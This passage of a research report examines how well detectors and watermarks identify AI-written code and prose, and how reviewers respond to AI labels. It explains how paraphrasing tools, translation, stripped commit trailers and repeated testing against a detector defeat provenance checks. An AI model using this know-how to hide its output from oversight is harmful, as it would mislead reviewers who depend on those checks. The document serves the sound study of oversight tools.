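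So the base rate explains much of the gap between the two headline figures, but not the higher recall. Recall may be higher partly because a pull request has a title and a description as well as commits, which gives a detector more to work with. Horikawa and colleagues made a closer comparison using commit messages and a balanced sample. Their best detector had a weighted F1 (the average for the agent and human classes) of 0.780, close to the 0.769 they cite for AgenTag at the same base rate with commit messages alone.

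AgenTag's 0.89 also comes from a test in which the same repository could supply both training and test examples. When Ghaleb used only repositories with both kinds of pull request and tested the system on repositories it had not seen, the F1 from titles and descriptions alone fell from 0.85 to 0.81. If recall were 81% and the false positive rate 19%, precision at a base rate of 5.9% would be about 21%.

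*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports an even higher F1 of 97.2%, but for the different task of identifying which of five agents submitted a pull request. The test included no human pull requests, and a classifier like this would have to attribute a person's work to one of the five agents. The result shows that agents differ from each other but doesn't establish that they differ from people.

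The classifier was also worse at recognising Claude Code than its average suggests. It missed 43% of Claude Code's pull requests, but these were only 1.4% of the total, while Codex, which was easy to recognise, made up 65%. AgenTag has the same difficulty. Its F1 for identifying Claude Code from text fell from 0.717 to 0.446 when Ghaleb removed the markers, while the scores for Codex and Copilot fell by about 0.01. AIDev finds Claude Code's pull requests by their trailer, so a test that leaves the trailer in is largely circular.

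### Some of the wrong flags may be right

All these precision figures depend on the "human" label being correct, and AgenTag provides evidence that it sometimes isn't. Ghaleb searched 6,618 pull requests that AIDev lists as human and found explicit signs of AI, such as a tool's co-author line or a link to an agent's session, in 334 of them (5.0%). Ghaleb had removed these signs from the detector's input, yet they appeared in 39.1% of the "human" pull requests that it scored as more than 90% likely to be an agent's, so many of its apparent mistakes were real AI work.

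Horikawa and colleagues excluded commits with recognised signatures from their human group, but unsigned AI work must remain in it. No one knows how many of the 590 commits counted as false positives were really written by agents, but if a quarter were, the detector's precision would be about 50% instead of 33%.

Unlabelled agent work can also make a detector look better than it is. AgenTag shows that Codex writes unusually short commit messages, with a median of 35 characters, so a detector that associates long messages with agents would tend to miss them. In the commit study, each unsigned Codex commit that the detector missed would have counted as a correctly recognised human commit. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that the direction of the overall bias is unknown. They also warn that finding commits with masked signatures is a different task from finding undisclosed AI use, because developers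 who keep the signature may work differently from those who remove it.

### The detectors mostly measure message length

In the median repository, a typical Claude Code commit message has 73 words and a typical human one has 10. The detectors rely mostly on this difference and the size of the change. Removing all information about the message lowered XGBoost's ROC AUC from 0.792 to 0.645, while removing any other group of measurements barely changed it. A detector given only the numbers of message words, changed lines and changed files had an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as with all 32 measurements.

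To test whether anything besides size distinguished agent commits from human ones, Horikawa and colleagues compared agent and human commits from the same repository, language and month, with similar message lengths and similar numbers of lines and files changed.

| Agent and detector | AUC, all commits | AUC, commits of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, XGBoost | 0.786 | 0.543 |
| Claude Code, TF-IDF | 0.860 | 0.600 |
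| Copilot, XGBoost | 0.824 | 0.692 |

For Claude Code, XGBoost was then little better than chance. This matters because Claude Code made most of the labelled agent commits in the study. The detector would have trouble telling Claude's work from that of a developer who wrote unusually thorough commit messages, and it would probably miss a Claude commit with a ten-word message.

The code itself helped much less. TF-IDF had an AUC of 0.716 on the diff alone, and among commits of similar size this fell to 0.533 for Claude Code and 0.545 for Copilot. The researchers also tried CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, in case it caught patterns that word counts miss, but its AUC on diffs alone was 0.589. AgenTag's F1 for separating agents from people was 0.65 from code alone, compared with 0.85 from the title and description. In earlier research on human programmers, by contrast, coding style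 gave the best clues to who wrote something. Agents may be harder to recognise this way because they tend to write conventional code.

A detector that relies on message length will also lose accuracy if people write longer messages. Human messages began getting longer before agents became common and have continued to do so since. Horikawa and colleagues trained XGBoost to separate agents' commits from human commits. Its AUC was 0.841 when the human commits came from 2023 and 2024, and 0.792 when they came from the agent period. Some of the longer "human" messages may have been written with AI, which would also make the two groups harder to separate.

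### Judging code without a message

Code can reach a reviewer without a commit message, for example as a file or a pasted function. A detector then has only the code to analyse, unless the model's operator has watermarked it. *SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 81 teams tried to distinguish human-written snippets from AI-generated ones.

The contest was difficult because the test snippets differed from the training snippets. *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026) describes 500,000 training examples, 91.5% of them in Python and the rest in C++ or Java. All were short solutions to algorithmic problems. The test added languages such as JavaScript, Go and PHP, as well as research and production code. The official score was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and AI code, so random guessing gets about 0.50.

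Ispas and Nisioi came sixth with 0.737. Their model was wrong on 20% of JavaScript snippets and 14% of C++ and Java snippets in a labelled part of the test, and another model they tried was wrong on 38% of the JavaScript. Patterns from one language can be misleading in another. In the training data, AI-written code was longer on average than human code in Python but shorter in C++ and Java.

Several detectors did worse than guessing. The organisers' baseline scored 0.305, and a simple word-pattern detector that Ispas and Nisioi built scored 0.266. *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026) reports results that suggest why. Its detector had an F1 of 0.9935 on its training data. On unseen languages and types of code, it still caught 88% of the AI-generated snippets (recall), but only 22% of the snippets it flagged were AI-generated (precision). That is possible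 only if AI wrote no more than about 25% of the test snippets, compared with 52% of the official training set. Again, a detector trained on data where AI code was common was tested where it was rarer, and this time the languages were unfamiliar too.

Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, had a similar problem and found a crude remedy in raising the cutoff. With the usual cutoff, which flags a snippet if the model rates it as more likely AI-made than not, their system scored 0.48, about the level of guessing. When they flagged only the snippets that the model classed as AI-made with complete certainty, it scored 0.698 and came tenth in the contest. A project that installs a detector has no contest organiser to mark its results, so it might never find out that its cutoff is wrong.

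Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, show a human-written function that sorts a list and returns the first half in one line. Their detector classified it as AI-generated, apparently because it was so concise and had no comments. The detector also classified a GPT-4 function with chatty comments as human-written. These mistakes are unsurprising because competent people and models often write short functions in much the same way.

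Real files often mix human and AI code. In another part of the contest, Skurla and colleagues' system had to sort code into four types. It did worst on code that was partly human and partly AI, which it most often confused with fully AI-written code. In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) took Python files from before the era of AI coding tools, had language models rewrite selected passages, and tested whether detectors could find the rewritten lines. The best F1 was 0.56 for single lines and 0.48 for continuous blocks. A reviewer who wanted to check only the AI-written parts of a file could not rely on detectors this inaccurate.

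### New agents and changed habits

A detector in use will also encounter agents that did not exist when it was trained. To simulate this, Horikawa and colleagues removed one agent at a time from the training data, along with every repository where it appeared, and tested the detector on that agent.

When Claude Code was left out of training, XGBoost's AUC for it was 0.702 and TF-IDF's was 0.524, which is close to guessing. TF-IDF had been the best method overall, so its advantage seems to have come largely from learning the vocabulary of particular agents. XGBoost identified only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at the cutoff chosen with the other agents. AUCs were at least 0.89 for Cursor, Devin and Jules, but these results rest on far fewer commits. Those detectors were also trained on many of Claude Code's long messages, which may have helped them recognise other wordy agents.

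Known agents change too. The researchers trained XGBoost only on commits from June 2025 and tested it on each later month. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August 2026 without retraining. Models trained on more recent commits showed the same dip, so the age of the training data doesn't explain the dip.

The drop in the detector's flags may have come from a change in how Copilot's work reached the projects. In February 2026, 26.3% of Copilot's commit messages had an "Initial plan" line. By April only 8.8% did, though the share later recovered. The line comes from a template that appears when maintainers squash a pull request into one commit. If this explanation is right, a change in merging habits was enough to make the detector less reliable for a while, even if Copilot was writing the same code as before. A team using the detector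 could easily have read the drop in flags as a drop in AI use.

The June 2025 detector's flags for Claude Code commits became weaker evidence over the following months, even though they were right more often. Precision rose from 2.8% to 32% because Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. By the odds calculation, a flag multiplied the odds of Claude Code's involvement by roughly ten at the start, but by only about four in August 2026. Recall never exceeded 9.1%.

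Retraining helps in some cases. With training data up to July 2026, TF-IDF's AUC for Claude Code in August was 0.801, compared with 0.631 for the version trained on data from June 2025. For Copilot, the researchers found no clear gain from a longer training history. Retraining also needs a steady supply of correctly labelled commits from at least some agents, so a detector can't replace labels altogether.

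### Ranking commits and labelling them

Suppose that maintainers have 10,000 new commits, about 590 of them by agents, and time to review 100 closely. A random 100 would include about six agent commits. The 1% with the highest XGBoost scores would include about 32, given the precision of 0.316 that Horikawa and colleagues found. For maintainers who want to look at agents' work, this is a fivefold improvement, and a wrong choice wastes only the time spent reviewing a human commit. But about 560 agent commits would still be outside the 100 they review.

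The same scores work much less well as labels. If a project that bans AI contributions used the best detector in the study and closed every flagged change, it would reject two human commits for each agent commit. Labelling the unflagged commits "human" would also be misleading. In the earlier example, agents made 297 of the 9,117 unflagged commits, or 3.3%. That is lower than the 5.9% among all commits, but a reviewer who applied less scrutiny to unflagged commits would be doing so for half of the agents' commits.

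Horikawa and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to decide what to review first, and requiring disclosure where a project needs to know who wrote a commit. They suggest an automated check that each commit has the required trailer. The check can only confirm that the trailer is present, so the project would still depend on contributors to fill it in truthfully.

Even for ranking, a project may not need to guess at authorship. The three-number detector, which used only the length of the message, the lines changed and the files changed, ranked commits about as well as the main XGBoost model. Maintainers can read all three numbers directly from the commit. If they want to look at large changes first, they can sort by size without deciding whether an AI was involved.

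## Can AI-written text be recognised by detectors or watermarks?

AI-written prose is usually easier to recognise than AI-written code. Prose offers many ways to express the same thought, so a model's preferences are more visible. Two kinds of detector rely on those preferences.

A likelihood-based detector uses a language model to calculate how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) is in the text. Chatbots tend to choose tokens that language models assign a high probability, so a text with few improbable tokens gets a high AI score. This method needs no examples of AI writing. Newer versions account for some subjects being more predictable than others. Binoculars, for example, compares how improbable the text is under one model with a baseline calculated from two models' predictions.

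Trained classifiers, which include most of the code detectors described earlier, learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing, so they may pick up patterns that hold only for those examples.

You can't infer much about a detector's accuracy from its type. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by second-language writers from before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The simplest likelihood-based methods flagged nearly all the manuscripts, but a classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019, also flagged 93%. Binoculars flagged almost none, which is less impressive given that *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) found that it also flagged almost no AI text at its official cutoff.

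### False alarms on human writing

Commercial detectors do much better, and outsiders have tested them several times. The most thorough audit, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages by well-known writers. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) used old peer reviews from computer science conferences. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used 5,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published by 2018.

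| Test | Human writing | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages of about 500 words | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Saha and colleagues | Peer reviews, 2013–2017 | 0% | 1% | not tested |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 scientific abstracts | 0.02% | not tested | not tested |

The percentages are false positive rates. Those for Jabarian and Imas are calculated as if a detector flags any text scoring above 0.5. In a smaller check, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero misclassified any of 200 human-written texts.

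Pangram's own *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports a false-positive rate of 0.004%, or one in 25,000, on academic essays, and quotes a rate of 0.51% from Turnitin, a competitor. No outside test is large enough to confirm a rate of one in 25,000. Nakajima and Mizuno saw one wrong flag in 5,000, which is compatible with Pangram's figure but also with a rate of 0.11%. At a university that receives 100,000 papers a year, the lower rate would mean four false accusations and the higher rate 110. Saha and colleagues add that detectors may have been trained on the old public texts that researchers use to test them, which would make the results look too good.

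Even so, a false positive rate near 0.1% is far below the 6.3% of the best code detector in the commit study. With a rate that low, a flag on ordinary prose is strong evidence that AI wrote it, even where AI text is fairly uncommon.

### Misses depend on the model

Detectors set up to avoid false alarms will miss some AI text, and independent estimates of how much they miss vary widely. On straightforward AI passages, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram missed 1% to 3%, depending on the model that wrote them, while Originality.ai missed 3% of one model's passages and 37% of another's. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai caught nearly everything that models wrote from a short, plain prompt, but missed 10%, 11% and 18% respectively when the models imitated a particular author. Scientific prose was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages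 by Google's Gemini.

Nakajima and Mizuno found the widest range of miss rates. They had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, condense PNAS abstracts into key points and then rewrite the abstracts from those points. Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's versions and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a recent open-weight model from Meta. These texts are harder to detect than most because they are short and their content comes from humans, but that applies equally to all 23 models.

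To find out why, the researchers trained their own classifiers, each set to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. A classifier trained on a model's own output caught nearly all of it. One trained only on Meta's earlier models caught more than 99% of the rewrites by the last model before Muse-Glimmer, but only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Most new releases did not cause such a drop. It happened when a model's vocabulary differed sharply from its predecessors'. Classifiers could also fail on older models, and those trained on OpenAI's latest models caught almost nothing written by GPT-4.

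An institution could respond by running a separate classifier for every model and flagging a text if any classifier identifies it as AI-written. In the study, this caught nearly all the AI text, but the classifiers' combined false alarms covered 11.9% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all 23 models kept false alarms at 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Any published miss rate therefore applies only to certain models at a certain date. Within weeks of Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram retired the version they had used.

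### Short, edited and second-language writing

Most of these tests used passages of a few hundred words, but many labels would have to cover shorter texts, such as a review comment or a pull request description. Jabarian and Imas also tested passages of under 50 words. The false positive rate in the worst genre reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, while Originality.ai gave no score for some of the passages. The samples were small, but higher error rates are to be expected on short texts, which contain fewer of the writing choices that a detector measures.

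Text that a person wrote and an AI polished is harder to classify, partly because it is unclear what the correct label is. Several conferences let reviewers use AI to improve the language of a review but not to write it. Saha and colleagues had language models polish human reviews in this way. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the results "AI", although both have a "mixed" label for partly human work. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If reviewers had polished all of them, a 3% error rate would have led to about 2,250 wrongful accusations.

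In 2026, NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions to its position paper track, 18.4% of the total, without review because the detector Pangram had flagged so much of their text. The conference also took authors' own declarations into account. Saha and colleagues explain that their 3% false-flag rate doesn't show those decisions were wrong, because Pangram judges a long document in separate windows and the conference acted only where it flagged at least half of them. If each window of a polished paper had an independent 3% chance of a false flag, at least half would almost never be flagged. But a writing style that confuses the detector in one window may well confuse it in the next, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

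A prose detector can't detect AI use in the work behind the prose. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) compared AI disclosures in economics working papers with the flags of a detector built for economics writing. Only about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use was flagged, and only about one in eight flagged papers disclosed it. Some of the mismatch comes from undisclosed use and detector errors. But about four in five disclosures mentioned coding, data work or analysis, which leave no trace in an introduction. Those uses matter more to a reviewer worried about a wrong result than whether AI wrote the prose.

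Detectors have wrongly flagged second-language writers more often than native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) presents the best-known evidence, first published in 2023. The detectors of the time wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native writers but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, and early detectors treated predictability as a sign of AI. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported that its detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts of under 300 words, but that is a vendor's finding about its own product.

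More recent outside evidence is encouraging for at least one commercial detector. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually none from before ChatGPT, and the researchers found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. GPTZero gave them free access, and this is a single programme whose applicants write English well. The free detectors that Park and colleagues examined still react to style. When a professional editor improved a manuscript, one detector's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%, although the authors and the content were the same. (One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.)

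### Text rewritten to sound human

Studies disagree on whether detectors can still catch AI text after it has been run through tools meant to make it pass as human. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer rewritten passages, while GPTZero missed around half or more. In Saha and colleagues' test, both detectors labelled most rewritten AI reviews as at least partly AI. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram's high scores on AI text largely disappeared after rewriting. The choice of rewriting tool probably explains the disagreement. In Wang and colleagues' figures, seven commercial detectors on average judged the output to be anything from mostly AI to almost certainly human, depending on the rewriting tool. A detector's miss rate on text from one rewriting tool therefore doesn't reliably predict its miss rate on text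 from another.

The rewriting also damages the text. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived, and each of the 11 commercial tools changed or lost at least one in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, some of which were only examples or terms, but 10 of the 11 tools changed or lost a number or name in at least a fifth of the documents. If a detector decides which texts get a close reading, some of the texts it misses will need fact-checking more than the original AI drafts did.

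### Ten percent of the web

Detectors are more reliable when estimating how much AI text a large collection contains. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) applied an open version of Pangram to 490,000 English-language web pages. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, though only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date.

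The estimate can be good even though the detector makes mistakes, because the mistakes can be corrected in bulk. If the detector's recall and false positive rate are known, the true share follows from the flagged share:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

The detector flagged about 1% of pages collected before ChatGPT, and nearly all of those flags must have been wrong. Assuming it still flags 1% of human pages, the true share of AI pages in July 2026 was 9.1% if the detector finds all of them and 11.4% if it finds only 80%, so "about one in ten" is right in both cases.

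The correction doesn't identify which flags were wrong. With a 1% false positive rate, about 9% of the flags in the July sample would be mistakes, and the proportion would be much higher on some sites. On university pages (.edu), the detector flagged about 0.5% before ChatGPT and about 1% in 2026. If the false positive rate there has stayed the same, roughly half of the recent flags are wrong. The same flag on a commercial site would probably be correct.

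A second detector doesn't settle individual cases either. Pew Research Center compared the open model with Pangram's commercial one on 62,370 pages in the methodology to *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* The two agreed on 96%, but mostly because both classed the great majority of pages as human. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.61. If the two models flag similar numbers of pages, these figures imply that each classes as human more than a third of the pages the other flags. The researchers warn against treating the result for a single page as definitive.

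Even a good estimate applies only to the kind of text in the sample. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which found that about half of new online articles were primarily AI-generated. Graphite sampled articles and listicles with publication dates, whereas Pew sampled every sort of page, including old ones. An editor who wants a base rate for submissions can't use either number and would need to sample the submissions.

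### The green-list watermark

A watermark avoids much of this guesswork because the model's operator deliberately puts a detectable pattern in the text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) introduced the best-known design.

Suppose a model has written "The committee rejected the" and gives high scores to "proposal", "plan" and "idea" as the next token. Watermarking software uses a secret key and the text just before to split the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and the rest. The split looks random to anyone without the key. The software then slightly raises the scores of green tokens, so if "plan" is green, the model becomes somewhat more likely to produce it. The software makes a new split for each token, so no word is favoured throughout the text and readers don't notice the watermark.

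To test a text, someone with the key recreates the split at every position and counts the green tokens. In the formula below, T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green, which is also the share of green tokens to expect in unmarked text. The test measures how far the count lies above chance, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

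In a 200-token passage with half the vocabulary green at each step, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A count of 130 gives a z of 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high. Unlike a classifier's error rate, this false-positive rate comes from the design of the test, so it doesn't depend on whether the author is a second-language writer or whether the model is new.

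The test is much weaker on short text, however. A 60-token message with the same proportion of green tokens, 39 out of 60, has a z of only 2.3. More than one in 100 unmarked messages would score that high by chance, which is too many for a system that checks thousands.

### Why code leaves little room for a mark

The watermark can influence the model's choice only where more than one token is plausible. Where one token is clearly right, the model will choose it whether or not it is green. These positions have low entropy, meaning there is little uncertainty about what comes next, and code has many of them. In Python, for example, the line that begins a function definition must start with "def" and end with a colon.

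Suppose that only 40 of the 200 tokens in a piece of code are free to vary. If the watermark makes 65% of those green, as in the passage above, that gives 26 green tokens. About 80 of the other 160 would be green by chance, bringing the total to about 106 and lowering z to about 0.85. About one in five unmarked programs would score at least as high, so this score can't reliably distinguish watermarked code from unmarked code.

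Knowing which 40 tokens were free would raise z, but only to 1.9 (26 green out of 40), which isn't enough. Raising the scores of green tokens further would strengthen the watermark, but where only one token is valid, it could push the model into writing code that doesn't run. The remaining option is to test more code, but with the same proportions it would take 5,000 tokens to get back to a z of 4.2, and many code changes are much shorter.

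The 40 free tokens are an assumption, but real code does have few free choices. *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured an entropy below 1 for more than 70% of code tokens, which is less uncertainty than a choice among two or three equally likely options. This shortage of choices also makes detectors, the paper's subject, less accurate. GPTZero had an average ROC AUC of 0.55 on one set of programming problems and 0.60 on another, barely better than guessing. Comments, documentation and commit messages leave more freedom, so a watermark could be detectable there, but a developer can rewrite or delete them without changing how the program runs.

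### Who marks text, and who can check it

Google was the first large AI company to deploy a text watermark widely. Its SynthID system, which began with images, has covered text since May 2024, according to PPC Land. SynthID-Text slightly adjusts the probabilities of the next token, and The Decoder reports that Google has released the method as open source. Google's *SynthID Detector* lists text from Gemini models among the content the company marks.

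Outsiders have had trouble finding out which Gemini text carries Google's SynthID watermark. In the developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a games developer asked whether text that programs obtain directly from Gemini is marked. The first person to answer said that it isn't and that Google had no plans to mark it, but later posted a correction saying that it is. Another person explained that no public tool can check text from Google's hosted models. The open-source detector works only for people who run a model themselves with their own keys.

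*Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (ICTjournal, 2026) reports that Google opened its detector to the general public in October 2026, but *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes it as a detector for images and videos. For now, a journal editor or a maintainer can't use Google's text watermark to route oversight.

Other companies are following, largely because EU law now requires providers to mark generated text. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models will watermark their text through small changes in word choice, according to Bergmann (2026) in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*. OpenAI is preparing a watermark for ChatGPT's text in the EU. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October, OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology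 "with significant limitations" and says it plans to give researchers access to detection first. Besides commercial secrecy, one reason for this caution is that anyone who can test a text as often as they like can keep editing it until the detector no longer finds the mark.

Ordinary rewording weakens a watermark because the signal consists of particular tokens in a particular order. If a paraphrase replaces half of the 200-token passage with unmarked wording, the expected count drops from 130 to 115 and z drops from 4.2 to 2.1. Translation replaces every token, so this kind of watermark should vanish. Google describes SynthID as robust to "a range of transformations", but that statement covers images, audio and video as well as text.

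Translation can also add a watermark. If a researcher writes a paper in Korean and a watermarked model translates it, the English version will carry the watermark throughout, although every idea in it is the researcher's. A positive test shows that a certain model chose the words but, like a verdict of "AI" on a polished review, it doesn't show who came up with the ideas.

A negative test shows much less than a positive one. Southern (2026) points out in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* that text without Claude's watermark may still be AI-generated. It could come from an older Claude model or from another company's model, whose watermark only that company can read. It could also come from an open-weight model. Watermarking is a step in the software that picks each token, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave that step out.

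Suppose that half of the AI text a journal receives comes from models whose watermarks it can check, and that the test recognises 90% of that half. The journal would find only 45% of the AI text, even if nobody tried to avoid detection. Its editors could rely on almost every flag, but they would have no grounds for reviewing unflagged papers less closely.

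## Do people review work differently when it is labelled as AI-made?

Even a correct label improves oversight only if it leads reviewers to check the work better. They might instead ignore the label, or think less of the author without finding any more mistakes. Comparing reviews of real AI-made and human-made changes can't show which of these happens, because the changes themselves differ. So researchers have run experiments in which reviewers see identical code and only the stated author, or the stated use of AI, varies.

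### Ratings of the code and its author

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft each review the same four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Every commit message ended by stating either that AI had helped generate the code or that no AI was used. The researchers randomly varied this statement and whether the supposed author was a junior ("Level 1") or principal engineer.

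The sentence about AI had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, ratings of the author's competence or the number of comments. The estimated effect on competence ratings was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to +0.06). But job titles did affect ratings of identical code. Participants rated engineers with a principal title 0.18 standard deviations more competent than those with a junior title, and rated their code 0.15 standard deviations higher. Senior and junior reviewers showed a similar bias. Of the two criteria in Amazon's reported sign-off rule, only seniority had a detectable effect on reviewers' judgement here.

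The result for AI is less certain than the sample size suggests, because the researchers did not check whether each participant had noticed the AI sentence, though some clearly had. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 with the AI label mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 without it. But the AI label was less prominent than the author's job title. It was one sentence in the commit message, while the title stayed on the screen in a header next to the author's name and photo. When participants had to state the author's level, only 48.1% of their answers matched the title shown. The researchers think participants gave their own judgement of the author's ability instead. If they are wrong, many participants overlooked even the job title.

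An earlier experiment by Gai, Hou and Tu at a large Chinese technology company did find a penalty for AI use. According to Çıtak's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025), 1,026 participants reviewed identical Python code. Their average competence rating, on an 11-point scale, was 6.80 for engineers described as working without AI and 6.18 for those described as using it, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations (d = −0.31). The penalty was twice as large for women (0.83 points) as for men (0.41). Ratings of the code barely differed, at 6.90 and 7.02, and chance could easily explain the gap. The participants apparently thought less of engineers who used AI but did not judge their code more critically.

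Butler and colleagues calculate that a penalty of this size would be about −0.28 in their units, which is outside their confidence interval. However, the average penalty would be smaller if some participants missed the label. Suppose the penalty was −0.28 when participants noticed the label and zero when they didn't. The average would still fall within the interval if they noticed it in fewer than about 46% of reviews (0.13 ÷ 0.28).

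### Time and attention

Ratings can miss changes in how people read. For *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), at Chalmers University of Technology, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written the code before AI coding tools were common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI. They showed the same passage with the label to some participants and without it to others.

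Participants looked at labelled code for longer. On a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to review, the label added around five seconds, or a third. On a more complex 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The label made little difference to passages that were quick to review.

The researchers measured thoroughness by the length of saccades, the eye's jumps between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The label had no clear effect on saccade length, although many participants said afterwards that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. But saccade length doesn't capture rereading. Someone who reads a passage twice, with jumps of the same length, may well be reviewing it more thoroughly, so the extra time wasn't necessarily wasted.

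The experiment also can't show that the word "AI" caused the extra time, because the label highlighted the code and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used that prompt in their review, and some repeatedly compared it with the code to see whether the tool had done what it was asked. Having the prompt may be more useful than the label itself. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a theory built from practitioners' discussions, describes missing intent as one reason AI code is hard to review. With no human author to ask, reviewers have to work out what the code was meant to do, which an ordinary commit trailer doesn't help with.

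Twelve of the 32 participants said they looked for different problems when code was labelled as AI-made. Those who trusted AI more focused on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less focused on logic. A policy of being "extra careful" with AI code therefore leaves each reviewer to decide what to look for.

Two student experiments from before the spread of large language models used automated program repair, software that generates bug fixes, as the machine author. In one, *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), ten students reviewed six fixes to a Java charting library, each credited to a person or a repair tool. The students looked more at the code when the supposed author was human and more at the tests when it was a machine. Overall time, acceptance and accuracy didn't differ significantly, but with only 30 reviews per label, the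 experiment could easily have missed a 20-point difference in accuracy.

In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), 37 students in a brain scanner judged pull requests after seeing a profile of the author as a man, a woman or a machine. They were less likely to accept pull requests attributed to a machine. But they saw each pull request for only 25 seconds, and people with so little time to read the code may rely more on who wrote it.

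Outside software, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran thirteen experiments for *The transparency dilemma*, covering tasks from communications and data analysis to art. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Participants trusted people less when they disclosed AI use, whether voluntarily or because they had to, and even less when somebody else exposed it. The experiments measured trust in the person, so they don't show whether a reader would check the work more carefully.

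### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Reviewers | How the label presented AI | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers, nearly all AI users | One sentence: an engineer used AI | None detected |
| Gai, Hou and Tu | 1,026 participants, many not AI users | An engineer used AI | Lower competence ratings, similar code ratings |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Highlighted code with tool name and prompt | More viewing time |
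| Bertram and colleagues | 10 students | A machine as the author | More attention to tests |
| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | A machine as the author | Fewer acceptances |
| Schilke and Reimann | Over 5,000 people in varied roles | A person used AI | Less trust in the person |

Familiarity with AI explains well the gap between the two company experiments. In the Chinese company, the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted its AI coding assistant. Butler and colleagues cite effect sizes of −0.46 for those reviewers and −0.02 for adopters. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to generate code. If users and non-users there had reacted like adopters and non-adopters in the Chinese company, the average penalty would have been about 0.03 standard deviations, far too small for the Microsoft experiment to detect.

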